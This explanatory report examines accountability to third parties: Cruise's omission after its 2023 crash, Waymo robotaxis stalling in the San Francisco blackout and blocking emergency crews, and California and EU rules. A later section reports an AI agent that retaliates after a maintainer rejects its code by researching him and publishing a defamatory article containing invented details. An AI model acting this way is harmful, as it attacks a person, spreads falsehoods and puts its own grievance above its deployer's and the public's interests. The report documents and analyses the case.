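GM announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise, and in February 2025 the company said the passenger service would not return. Cruise never regained its driverless permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

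The three fines total about $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise had reported or left out, not for running over the woman or dragging her. She received a settlement of more than $8 million, according to the local news site The Frisc.

### How an omission can cost more trust than an error

Koopman argues that the communication failure, more than the crash, was probably the main reason Cruise had to shut down. The fines support this view, but it is less clear that the suspension does. The car's behavior was one of the DMV's two grounds for the suspension, and the agency had already got Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023 after a collision with a fire truck and other incidents. The DMV also learned about the dragging and the omission at about the same time, so nobody can know what it would have done if Cruise had been frank on October 3.

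An omission might still do more damage, because a pedestrian can't inspect a robotaxi's software and has to trust the company instead. Regulators can demand data, but they also depend on the company to point out what matters. After the DMV and the highway patrol complained about the October 3 briefing, a Cruise vice president told colleagues that officials "rely on us a lot more than we anticipate". The 737 MAX pilots were in a similar position before they learned about MCAS.

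When a company hides an error, people have reason to doubt its other statements as well as its cars. Suppose a resident has read the company's accounts of 100 minor incidents, all saying that the car behaved properly afterwards. Then a car drags someone. If the resident believes the other accounts, the cars have failed in one of 101 incidents, or about 1%. Now the resident learns that the company hid the dragging, and suspects that one in ten of the other accounts leaves out something similar. The estimate rises to 11 in 101, or about 11%.

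The result depends on how far the suspicion spreads. If the resident doubts only one account in 100, the omission adds no more than the error did. Some wider suspicion of Cruise was justified. When the company reviewed its earlier crash reports to NHTSA, it found four that needed more detail about what the software had done.

An omission also reduces trust only if people discover it. Here, firefighters had been at the scene and city officials had watched the full video. A company that expects nobody to find out may keep the public's trust by saying nothing, and people will then trust its cars more than they should.

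### What San Francisco's polls can show

The crash and the omission did not turn San Franciscans against robotaxis for good, and support later rose sharply. In polls published by GrowSF, 44% of voters supported allowing driverless passenger service in September 2023 and 51% opposed it. By July 2025, 67% supported it and 29% opposed it. Cruise had gone by then, and most residents would have had Waymo in mind.

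The polling firm FM3 interviewed 802 voters for the July 2025 poll, which had a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the 2023 sample was about as large, chance could account for roughly five points of the 23-point rise in support. GrowSF is an advocacy group, but the published question is neutral. However, respondents were asked whether they would allow the service, not whether they trust it.

The rise is consistent with people blaming Cruise rather than robotaxis in general. But the first poll came before the crash, so it can't show whether the crash reduced support, or by how much.

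It also came just after an unusually bad month. San Francisco's transport agency counted 200 robotaxi incidents in August 2023 and ten in November, after Cruise had left, The Frisc reports. These numbers are rough because the agency relied heavily on social media and reports from city employees. Julia Friedlander, who worked on automated driving policy at the agency, thought the drop came from having fewer robotaxis on the road and perhaps also from better driving by Waymo. Voters could have warmed to robotaxis because they saw fewer of them stuck in the road, whatever they thought of either company's honesty.

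Riding in the cars may also explain some of the rise. By September 2025, Waymo was carrying 1.37 million passengers a month in California, according to the California State Assembly. GrowSF credits familiarity and Waymo's safety record. In the July poll, the most common reason supporters gave was that the cars are safer than human drivers (30%), followed by dependable or efficient service (18%). None of the reasons GrowSF lists concerns how openly a company reports its crashes, but people may not think about that until a company is caught withholding information.

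A better test would have been to survey people about Cruise and Waymo by name, once before the crash and again after the suspension. If people's trust depends on the company that explains the car's behavior, support for Cruise should have fallen much further than support for Waymo.

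## Stalled robotaxis and emergency crews in 2025 and 2026

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo ran by far the largest driverless service now that Cruise was gone. Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymos stopped at intersections or in traffic lanes, some of them in the way of fire engines and an ambulance.

### How remote assistance works and how it failed

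When a Waymo's software can't confidently determine how to proceed, it can request help from a person in a remote assistance center. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), these agents see live video from the car and a 3D picture of what its sensors have detected. They might indicate which lane a row of cones closes, or suggest a path. They don't steer the car, and its software can reject their advice.

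In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for its fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). One agent for every 43 cars may be enough on a normal day, but outsiders can't check this. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

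Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But sometimes a car sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days.

A single broken light produces few such requests, but a blackout produces them all over the city at once. Waits can grow long even if requests arrive only modestly faster than agents can answer them. Suppose the agents can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, cars usually get a quick answer. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 15 minutes. The stopped cars also hold up other Waymos, which may then need help themselves.

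Something like this happened on December 20. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. By its account, they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, agents took longer to reply, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Nine minutes earlier, Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted that a Waymo was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

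The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. Some officials and reporters described these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, which can't be right if only 829 cars were there. The count also includes stops in ordinary traffic. Even if all the long stops had been at dark signals, the cars crossed more than four dark signals for each one. Still, a single stalled car can block a lane for everyone behind it. After more than 96% of the long stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the others.

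Waymo now marks a region as blacked out so that cars there send agents fewer requests about dark signals, and it has added an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests. Whether sending fewer requests makes crossings riskier depends on how often agents used to tell cars to wait, which Waymo's explanations don't include. If agents nearly always said yes, the checks mostly caused delay, but if they caught one dangerous crossing in every 50 requests, the cars now need another way to catch it. Agents can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an agent.

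### Three days without an explanation

On Saturday night, people stuck behind the cars could see dark traffic signals and blinking hazard lights, but they couldn't tell why the cars weren't moving. On Sunday, Waymo said that its cars had stopped for longer than usual to confirm the state of the intersections. It didn't say why that took so long, and it declined to answer further questions, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

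Several experts suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection. On Monday, a Waymo spokesperson seemed to confirm this, saying that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some answers (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*). But in its fuller account on Tuesday, the company blamed the spike in requests and didn't mention connectivity.

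Before that account appeared, Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, offered three possible explanations. Each would call for a different remedy:

- The cars had lost all wireless communication. More agents would not have helped, and any disaster that took down the network could stop the cars again.
- The agents could reach the cars, but the software rejected everything they suggested. Waymo would then have to change how the software weighs advice.
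- Requests exceeded what the agents could handle, and a poor system for sorting and assigning them made the delays worse. Waymo would then need more staff, a better queue or fewer requests.

Waymo's account best fits the last of these. The company later told city supervisors that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems, which suggests that it may also have had trouble sorting them.

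Philip Koopman had reached a similar conclusion in Fortune before Waymo explained the episode, calling it an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo's account largely supports him, although the rule that made the cars send requests and wait was part of their software, and Waymo responded partly by changing it.

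Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on January 9, Waymo's representative refused to tell the CPUC how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, the company released the number of stops. In March, it still declined to tell supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

### Emergency crews as third parties

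Fire crews can't avoid robotaxis by taking a quieter street, as a cyclist who distrusts them can, because they have to get to the fire. On December 20, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and Waymos blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

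Crews can call a Waymo hotline to get a car moved. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times that day, and one call took 53 minutes to reach a person, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo said the surge in remote assistance requests, which had stopped the cars, also delayed answers on the hotline. Waymo apologized at the March hearing, and its representative Sam Cooper admitted that the company "did not perform well".

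In Austin, crews reached Waymo much faster, but its cars still delayed them. At about 2 a.m. on March 1, 2026, a gunman killed three people in the city's bar district. A Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger stopped sideways across a nearby street during a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes what a bystander's video shows. A police officer scanned a QR code on the car to contact Waymo and got in about 30 seconds later. He took nearly another minute to disengage the automation and drive the car into a parking garage. The ambulance took another route. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes.

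The Austin Chronicle reports that minutes later, firefighters found four or five Waymos queued at another intersection, with ambulances lining up behind them. Firefighters and police tried to wave the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after the crews contacted remote assistance.

The county's emergency medical service said the first blockage had no significant impact on patient care, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*. This is plausible, because the ambulance had another way through. But the statement doesn't cover the line of ambulances at the second intersection.

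William White, an Austin police lieutenant, told federal regulators that Waymos often fail to respond to hand signals, contrary to what the company had told first responders. Such misplaced trust can waste time, because an officer who expects the car to obey will keep waving instead of going straight to the QR code. Austin police had noticed since July 2023 that driverless cars struggled with people directing traffic, more than three years before Waymo's November 2026 recall over manually directed intersections.

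### What crews do differently now

Emergency crews increasingly have to deal with stalled robotaxis themselves. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which first responders took control of a Waymo. In San Francisco, police officers have to put their heads inside the cars to talk to remote staff, so their department has asked for external microphones. Austin's crews expect companies to set a virtual boundary, or geofence, that keeps their cars about 1,000 feet away from major emergencies. On March 1, the geofence was set late and was much smaller than crews expected.

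Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 emergency responders in person. The training probably saved time in Austin, where the officer followed the procedure in Waymo's guide, but it also gives crews another job. An officer who gets behind the wheel becomes the car's operator for a short time, without having chosen the system and while other people need help. Smith writes that first responders in such cities are "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles. At the March hearing, Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too heavily on first responders to remove disabled cars.

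In a private meeting that month, officials from both cities told NHTSA that the cars were getting worse, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. A San Francisco fire official said that Waymos now frequently blocked fire stations and that "their default is to freeze."

Waymo says, however, that unusual incidents have become less frequent relative to its growth. Both could be true. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) puts the company's fleet at nearly 4,000 cars, up from about 700 early the year before. If a city had five times as many Waymos and each stalled half as often, its crews would meet two and a half times as many stalled cars. A fire captain would then be right to expect more trouble on the way to a fire, even though passengers had good reason to trust each car more.

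Despite the crews' complaints, White told the regulators that first responders wanted the companies to succeed. California has since required companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, which should help when a crew needs a car moved.

### The crowds on July 4

Waymo's blackout fix dealt with dark traffic lights, so it was little help on July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. The company had prepared by sending an employee to the city's emergency operations center, restricting where people could hail its cars, and having a team ready to take manual control of any that got stuck.

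Even so, reports of stalled Waymos began more than two hours before the show. Several cars ran out of battery power, and clearing them took two hours because tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic. Some drivers were stuck behind Waymos for more than three hours, and buses were trapped too. Waymo said the problems had several causes and that its cars had "contributed to congestion" in one neighborhood. Such a large crowd would have caused delays without any robotaxis, and the published accounts don't separate those delays from the ones the Waymos caused.

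Four days later, NHTSA (2026) told developers of driverless cars that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are "edge cases", the industry's term for rare situations its systems haven't learned to handle. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar point about crowds. He told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Star, that some of these situations are unusual for autonomous vehicles but not necessarily for transportation in general.

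### Why crash statistics miss this harm

Waymo answers much of this criticism by saying that it has 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is exactly right, it may leave out the blocked ambulances, because a stalled car usually doesn't hit anything. If a patient dies after a delay, the cause of death will be recorded as a heart attack or a gunshot wound. Even a doctor may not know whether the patient would have lived if the ambulance had arrived ten minutes earlier.

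Regulators have also been slower to collect data on stops than on collisions. The CPUC noted earlier that its programs didn't require detailed information on stoppages. It has since defined a reportable stop as one that lasts at least two minutes and in which the car can't proceed without outside help. But Waymo still claims confidentiality for the figures in its quarterly reports, and it released its December count as an exception.

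CNN (2026) searched police reports, calls for service and city council meeting records, and found hundreds of incidents in which Waymos had trouble with everyday situations. Some failed to stop for emergency vehicles or blocked their route. CNN called the incidents a snapshot because federal and state rules don't require Waymo to fully track near misses. SFist adds that police often have to help stalled cars or check on passengers who don't get out, sometimes because they are drunk and asleep.

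Waymo replied that these incidents are a tiny fraction of its more than half a million rides a week. It also said it had more than halved the number of emergency calls it makes about passengers. The reply is partly fair, because a collection of complaints can't show how often rides go wrong. But a fire crew needs to know how often robotaxis delay emergency responses, and that can't be worked out from the number of uneventful rides.

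### When a cautious stop moves the risk

Stopping is often the right response to uncertainty. Spencer Penn, a former Waymo product manager, told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that it would be worse if the cars kept driving aimlessly and caused damage. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in 2023 would have done much less harm if it had stayed where it was. The problem in San Francisco was that many cars stopped in traffic and stayed there.

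Suppose a car at a dark intersection can't determine whether it is safe to cross. Crossing carries a ten-in-a-million risk of serious harm in a crash, split equally between its passengers and other people. Waiting avoids that risk, but each minute the car is stopped in the lane adds a two-in-a-million risk that a delayed ambulance leads to serious harm for a patient elsewhere.

| | Risk to passengers, per million | Risk to others, per million | Total |
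|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait 4 minutes | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait 10 minutes | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A two-minute wait makes everyone safer than if the car had gone ahead. A four-minute wait still reduces the total risk but leaves people outside the car worse off. After five minutes, the total risk is higher too. The passengers are safest if the car waits, however long it takes. In a citywide emergency, each minute of waiting would probably add more risk, because more people need ambulances and other routes may also be blocked.

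Crash statistics would show only the benefit of waiting, so a company that judged its cars by them alone would have little reason to shorten the ten-minute wait, even though the wait doubles the total risk in this example.

A car that pulled out of traffic before asking for help would avoid much of this trade-off, if it could do so safely. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's technical standard should set a minimum for what counts as a low-risk stop. In his view, a system that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation.

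## The AI agent that published an attack on a software volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib. Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and it gets about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which changes go into the software, and Shambaugh had rejected one that the agent submitted. Police officers in Austin could reach Waymo by scanning a QR code on a stalled car, but Shambaugh had no similar way to reach whoever was responsible for the agent.

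### From a rejected contribution to an apology

Shambaugh described the episode in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, starting with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model act by itself from a person's computer. OpenClaw had been out for about two weeks.

On February 10, the agent submitted a small change to make some of matplotlib's code faster. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, a partial copy of the submission, cites benchmarks in which the new code took 24% to 36% less time. Shambaugh had found this improvement and run the benchmarks, but had left the coding to others because the project sets aside easy tasks to help new programmers get started.

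He closed the contribution and, according to Mossdorf's *WTF*, explained that the agent's website identified it as an AI agent and that the task was meant for human contributors. Matplotlib also required a human who understood the code to be involved in any new code contribution.

The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him, and published an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog. In it, the agent accused him of prejudice, speculated that he was insecure and afraid of being replaced, and presented some invented details as fact. It also complained that matplotlib had accepted a 25% improvement from Shambaugh but refused the agent's 36%, although the 36% figure came from his own benchmarks. The agent posted a link to the article in the discussion of its contribution and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison,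 2026).

All this took less than eight hours. Within about a day, the agent apologized in a post titled *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, which survives as a copy on Longterm Wiki. It wrote that it had crossed a line and should have asked for clarification. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

On February 12, Shambaugh published his first post and asked whoever had deployed the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. The deployer came forward six days after the attack, without giving a name.

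### Who decided to attack him

The deployer (most accounts say "operator") called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to the statement, which Shambaugh quotes on The Shamblog, the deployer mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported other people's comments, the deployer usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they responded to the complaints that followed only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

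Read literally, one line of the statement says the deployer *did* tell the agent how to respond, but the context suggests a missing "not". The statement does not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. It includes an apology, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

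Shambaugh considered three explanations and put odds on them:

- The agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval (75%).
- The deployer told it to, or saw the article coming and approved it (20%).
- A person wrote the article or prompted a chatbot for it, and only pretended to be an agent (5%).

The best evidence against the third explanation is the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share code. According to records Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept this up by hand. However, Shambaugh cites an early estimate that people posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, so it was common for people to pose as agents.

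The records are much less useful for separating the first two explanations. Someone could have typed one instruction in a minute, and the rest of the 59 hours would look the same in the records. In an interview for Weiss's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh agreed that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time. Even if the records ruled out the third explanation, his probabilities for the other two would only become 79% and 21%.

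The article's style and the speed at which it was written are weak evidence that the agent acted on its own, since it would have written just as fast and in the same style if someone had told it to. The agent's apology and the lack of attacks on anyone else are stronger evidence, because both would be odd behavior for a troll. The agent also wrote that its deployer gave it guidance only after the attack, but in the same comment it seemed to say that it had deployed itself, so its account of its own instructions is not very reliable.

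However, the deployer is anonymous, had a motive to play down their part, and could have messaged the agent at any time. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an attack on its own, but that prompting one to do it would also be trivial. Somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story began to spread. This suggests a possible profit motive, although Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists were responsible.

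So the first explanation is the most likely, but much of the evidence that favors it over the second comes from the deployer or the agent. The first explanation also does not clear the deployer of responsibility, because by the deployer's own account, the agent reported what people were saying to it and the deployer told it not to ask.

Shambaugh argues that the answer makes little difference to everyone else, because targeted harassment has become easy either way. That is true for the person under attack, but preventing the next attack may depend on the answer. Requiring agents to wait for approval before publishing anything about a named person would probably have stopped a careless deployer's agent, but it would not stop a deployer who wanted the attack.

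### What the instruction file can explain

An OpenClaw agent's personality comes from a file called SOUL.md, which both the deployer and the agent can edit. The version the deployer released calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when it is right. It also says "Don't be an asshole" and forbids leaking private information. Nothing in it mentions attacking people, and Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

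The file helps explain the article's tone. Shambaugh told Weiss that language models play whatever role the text in front of them suggests, and that the internet has plenty of examples of opinionated people lashing out. A separate instruction probably had more influence on the form of the response. The deployer had told the agent to blog frequently about its work and its dealings with people on GitHub, and an agent with the same personality but no blog might only have left a rude comment.

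The file can't explain why the agent did this once and not at other times. The agent presumably had much the same file when it dealt with other projects, and Shambaugh knew of no other attacks. The difference may have been the wording of his rejection, chance, or the AI model in use at the time, since the deployer switched between models from several companies. To find out how much the combative lines mattered, researchers would have to give many copies of the agent the same rejection, some with those lines in the file and some without, and count the attacks.

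It is also unclear who wrote the file. Some lines contain mistakes that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others read like AI text. The deployer did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh thinks the deployer most likely wrote some lines and the agent added or changed others. The agent published nearly the same file on its blog, but the deployer could post there too, so the match is weak evidence that the file is genuine.

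If such an ordinary file was enough to lead to the attack, deployers will get little warning from experience. Suppose people run 200,000 agents like this one, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking a stranger in any month. A deployer who ran one agent for a year would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no attack, and so would have good reason to think it harmless. Yet together the agents would attack about 20 strangers every month.

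### What Shambaugh could not find out or stop

Shambaugh learned about the article from the link in the discussion, after it was already public, so he had no chance to correct it first. The agent's website identified it as an agent but didn't name its owner. In the article, the agent gave a reason for its anger, but Shambaugh couldn't find out whether anyone had ordered it to publish or what its instructions were.

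Shambaugh also had no way to stop the agent. He could close its contributions to matplotlib, but it would keep running on a stranger's machine. After the deployer came forward, he asked them to shut it down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

In the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the volunteer says it is impossible to find out whose computer such an agent runs on. That slightly overstates the difficulty. He later told Weiss that a subpoena to GitHub might produce an email address, and a second to the email provider might lead to a person. But few people would go to court over a blog post, and an attack can spread long before a court acts.

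Elliot Slade knew which company to blame for his robotaxi ride through the closed lane, and California knew whose cars to bar from its freeways. But no company ran MJ Rathbun. Its software was free to download, and its deployer used models from several companies, so none of those companies could see everything the agent did.

Shambaugh had access to more information than the people stuck behind stalled Waymos. The agent's activity on GitHub was public, so a stranger could show him within days how to analyze it. Waymo at first refused to tell even its regulator how many cars had stalled.

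The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. He guessed that an AI tool had made them up after failing to open his blog, and the site admitted that AI had fabricated them. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologized and took responsibility. Shambaugh thinks accountability worked here, because readers knew whom to be angry with. The agent had also apologized, but its article stayed up and no identifiable person took responsibility for it.

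Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its article. This is poor evidence of how much people trust agents, because it covers only the comments he saw and some commenters may simply have agreed that code should be judged on its merits. A few commenters may have been agents themselves, since at least one comment under his own posts came from a self-declared OpenClaw agent.

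He was also unusually well prepared. He recognized the author as an agent, so he did not fear that an obsessive stranger might come after him. His personal information had already been removed from data brokers' files, and he had time to write a detailed reply. He told Weiss that the article hadn't bothered him personally and that he didn't consider it libelous, although he calls it defamatory in his posts. He worried that other people would believe it, including an employer who asks a chatbot to review a job application.

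### How maintainers have responded

Matplotlib already required human involvement, so it did not need a new rule. The maintainers later decided that the faster code was too fragile to be worth adding, whoever wrote it. Shambaugh still volunteers, and told Weiss that he was more excited about it than before. He uses AI himself for routine code. He wrote his reply to the agent mostly for future agents that might read the page, to show them how to contribute usefully. He has also called for rules that would make agents traceable to the people responsible for them.

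Other projects have had more trouble with the volume of AI contributions than with personal attacks. Geerling, who manages more than 300 projects, has seen more poor AI contributions to them. Geerling's *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* reports that GitHub now lets projects switch off all outside contributions. This keeps out agents, but it also shuts out the beginners Shambaugh had saved his easy task for.

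At the 2026 EuroPython conference, fifteen maintainers discussed AI tools for more than two hours. Wasser (2026) reports in *When the Human Disappears* that they talked more about losing contact with people than about the time reviewing takes. Some had embraced the tools, while others refused to use them, and some of those had left the industry. One maintainer redid small fixes from bots by hand to avoid giving an agent credit. Another accused a human contributor of being an agent.

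Such mistakes are hard to avoid. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 contributors are agents, and a maintainer recognizes 90% of them but mistakes 5% of the people for agents. The maintainer will then suspect 90 agents and 45 people, so a third of the suspects are human. If agents start to write more like people and the maintainer recognizes only half of them, nearly half of the suspects will be human. Some honest newcomers will therefore fall under suspicion because other people use agents.

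Wasser, who maintains a tool that credits contributors to software projects, also describes a later case. She recently banned an account that was "clearly an agent". Within hours, it had posted pointless reviews and submitted dozens of changes for problems that nobody had yet judged worth fixing. It attacked no one, but a volunteer had to clean up after it. Similarly, in December 2025, before the matplotlib case, agents from a project called AI Village sent well-known programmers unsolicited "acts of kindness" that Willison considered a waste of their time.

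Harassment by agents is still poorly documented. In November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, Matias (2026) asked whether anyone was collecting examples. Evidence on trust is also limited. Fifteen maintainers at a conference can show what worries people in their position, but not how far the wider public trusts other people's agents.

Wasser has heard of agent accounts that make useful contributions until people trust them and then do harm. She gives no details, but the account she banned seemed to be gaining a standing in hours that normally takes weeks or months to build. A good record is also weaker evidence about an agent than about a person, because a deployer can change the agent's model or instructions overnight. Shambaugh told Weiss that an agent with a different core personality is in effect a different entity, even if it keeps the same name and account.

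## Legal duties and technical proposals for people affected by systems they did not choose

Scott Shambaugh had to appeal on his blog to find out who ran the agent that attacked him. People who run AI agents need no license, but a robotaxi company in California needs a permit that the state can suspend. Third parties could want four things from both kinds of deployer: notice that a machine is acting, a reason for what it did, a person to reach, and a way to stop the machine or keep it out.

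California's robotaxi rules cover much of this, but they give most of the powers to police and emergency crews. European law gives individuals a right to be told the reasons for decisions about them, but only for certain decisions. Most of the ideas for AI agents are still proposals.

### California's powers over robotaxis

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) set out the main powers, and the state's DMV adopted detailed regulations on April 28, 2026. The powers in the first three rows of this table took effect on July 1.

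| Power | Who may use it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer who sees an apparent traffic violation | Pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |
| Emergency phone line, and a voice link in each car | Emergency response officials | Answer within 30 seconds |
| Geofencing message | Emergency response officials | Within two minutes, direct its cars to leave or avoid an area |
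| Request for information | The DMV | Explain an incident and supply the data and video the DMV asks for |

A notice of noncompliance is like a traffic ticket without a fine. It does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest the notice. Land Line reports that critics have pointed out that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to pass one on.

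Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV can question a company on several grounds, including a notice issued by an officer after a traffic stop. A company that breaks the reporting rules can lose its permit, but the rules set no number of notices that would trigger a penalty. The officer leaves the notice in the car, so the DMV depends on the company to send it in, much as it depended on Cruise to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

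The lack of a fine probably matters less than it seems. Philip Koopman said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that keeping count might arguably be enough. A hundred $300 fines a week would cost Waymo about six cents for each of its half-million weekly rides, much less than losing access to the freeways costs it.

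The 30-second rule addresses emergency crews' complaints about slow hotlines. Whoever answers must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The company must answer within 30 seconds, but it has no deadline for clearing the street.

The geofencing rule similarly gives a company two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area, but sets no deadline for getting them out. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency narrowed its draft after commenters objected that it went further than the statute. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makes the rule sound stricter than it is by stating that cars inside the zone must exit and that no others may enter. A fire captain who had read only the announcement might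 expect the cars to be gone sooner than they are.

Officials can use geofencing only in an emergency, which the law defines as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action. Planned roadworks and a fireworks show the city has known about for months don't fit that definition well. The law's open-ended list of emergency response officials includes dispatchers, police and first responders, but doesn't mention road crews. So when Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes in the autumn, the crews working there had no clear right to order the cars away.

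Third parties had to rely on the DMV, which can restrict a permit immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", as it did with Waymo in November. The term means a substantial likelihood that someone will be severely injured before an investigation can finish. The company can ask for a hearing, but the restriction stays in place in the meantime. This power seems well suited to protecting people who can't act for themselves, though the DMV used it only after repeated incidents.

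### What an ordinary pedestrian gets

A pedestrian can't issue any of these orders. The rules require an indicator inside the cabin that shows when the automation is on, and written notice to local authorities about where and when the cars will run. Neither is meant for people on the street, although they can usually tell that a car is driving itself because the driver's seat is empty.

Robotaxi passengers must have a way to talk to the company's remote staff if something goes wrong, but pedestrians have no such right. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian must be able to provide its owner's details, though a near miss creates no similar duty. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines personal information as data linked to a vehicle's owner, lessee or passengers, so its privacy protections don't cover pedestrians filmed by the vehicle's cameras.

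A pedestrian can complain, however. A credible report from the public or on a publicly accessible platform is enough for the DMV to ask a company about the cause of an incident, any video of it, and what the company has done to prevent another. A company that doesn't respond can lose its permit. But the company has to answer the DMV, not the person who complained, and nobody has to tell that person what the answer was. The person can file a public records request, which may produce a copy of the answer without the parts the company has marked as confidential.

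Companies must also report regularly to the DMV. For cars in commercial service, they report collisions under the federal timetable and report miles driven and "immobilizations" every quarter. For each immobilization, they must state how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire station. Fire crews lacked this sort of information after the San Francisco blackout.

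The definition is narrow, though. A stop counts only if the car was in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. At most 63 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the blackout would have counted, even though a car that later recovers can delay an ambulance just as long.

The cyclist in the invented case at the start couldn't tell whether the car had braked for a child or a plastic bag. Another required report comes close to providing that information. When a car on a testing permit brakes hard on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, the company must report what kind of object the software was reacting to, and one option is "no recognized object". A company applying to start commercial service must submit a year of these reports. Once it has the permit, it no longer has to file them for the cars in that service, which will meet far more cyclists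 than the test cars did.

If every pedestrian could stop a robotaxi, a robber could use that power to trap a passenger, which is a good reason not to grant it. Explaining a car's behavior doesn't create this risk, because it gives no one control over the car. California could, for example, require companies to answer written complaints within a month.

### Reasons for automated decisions in Europe

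The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a stronger claim to reasons, but only when a decision about them is fully automated. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

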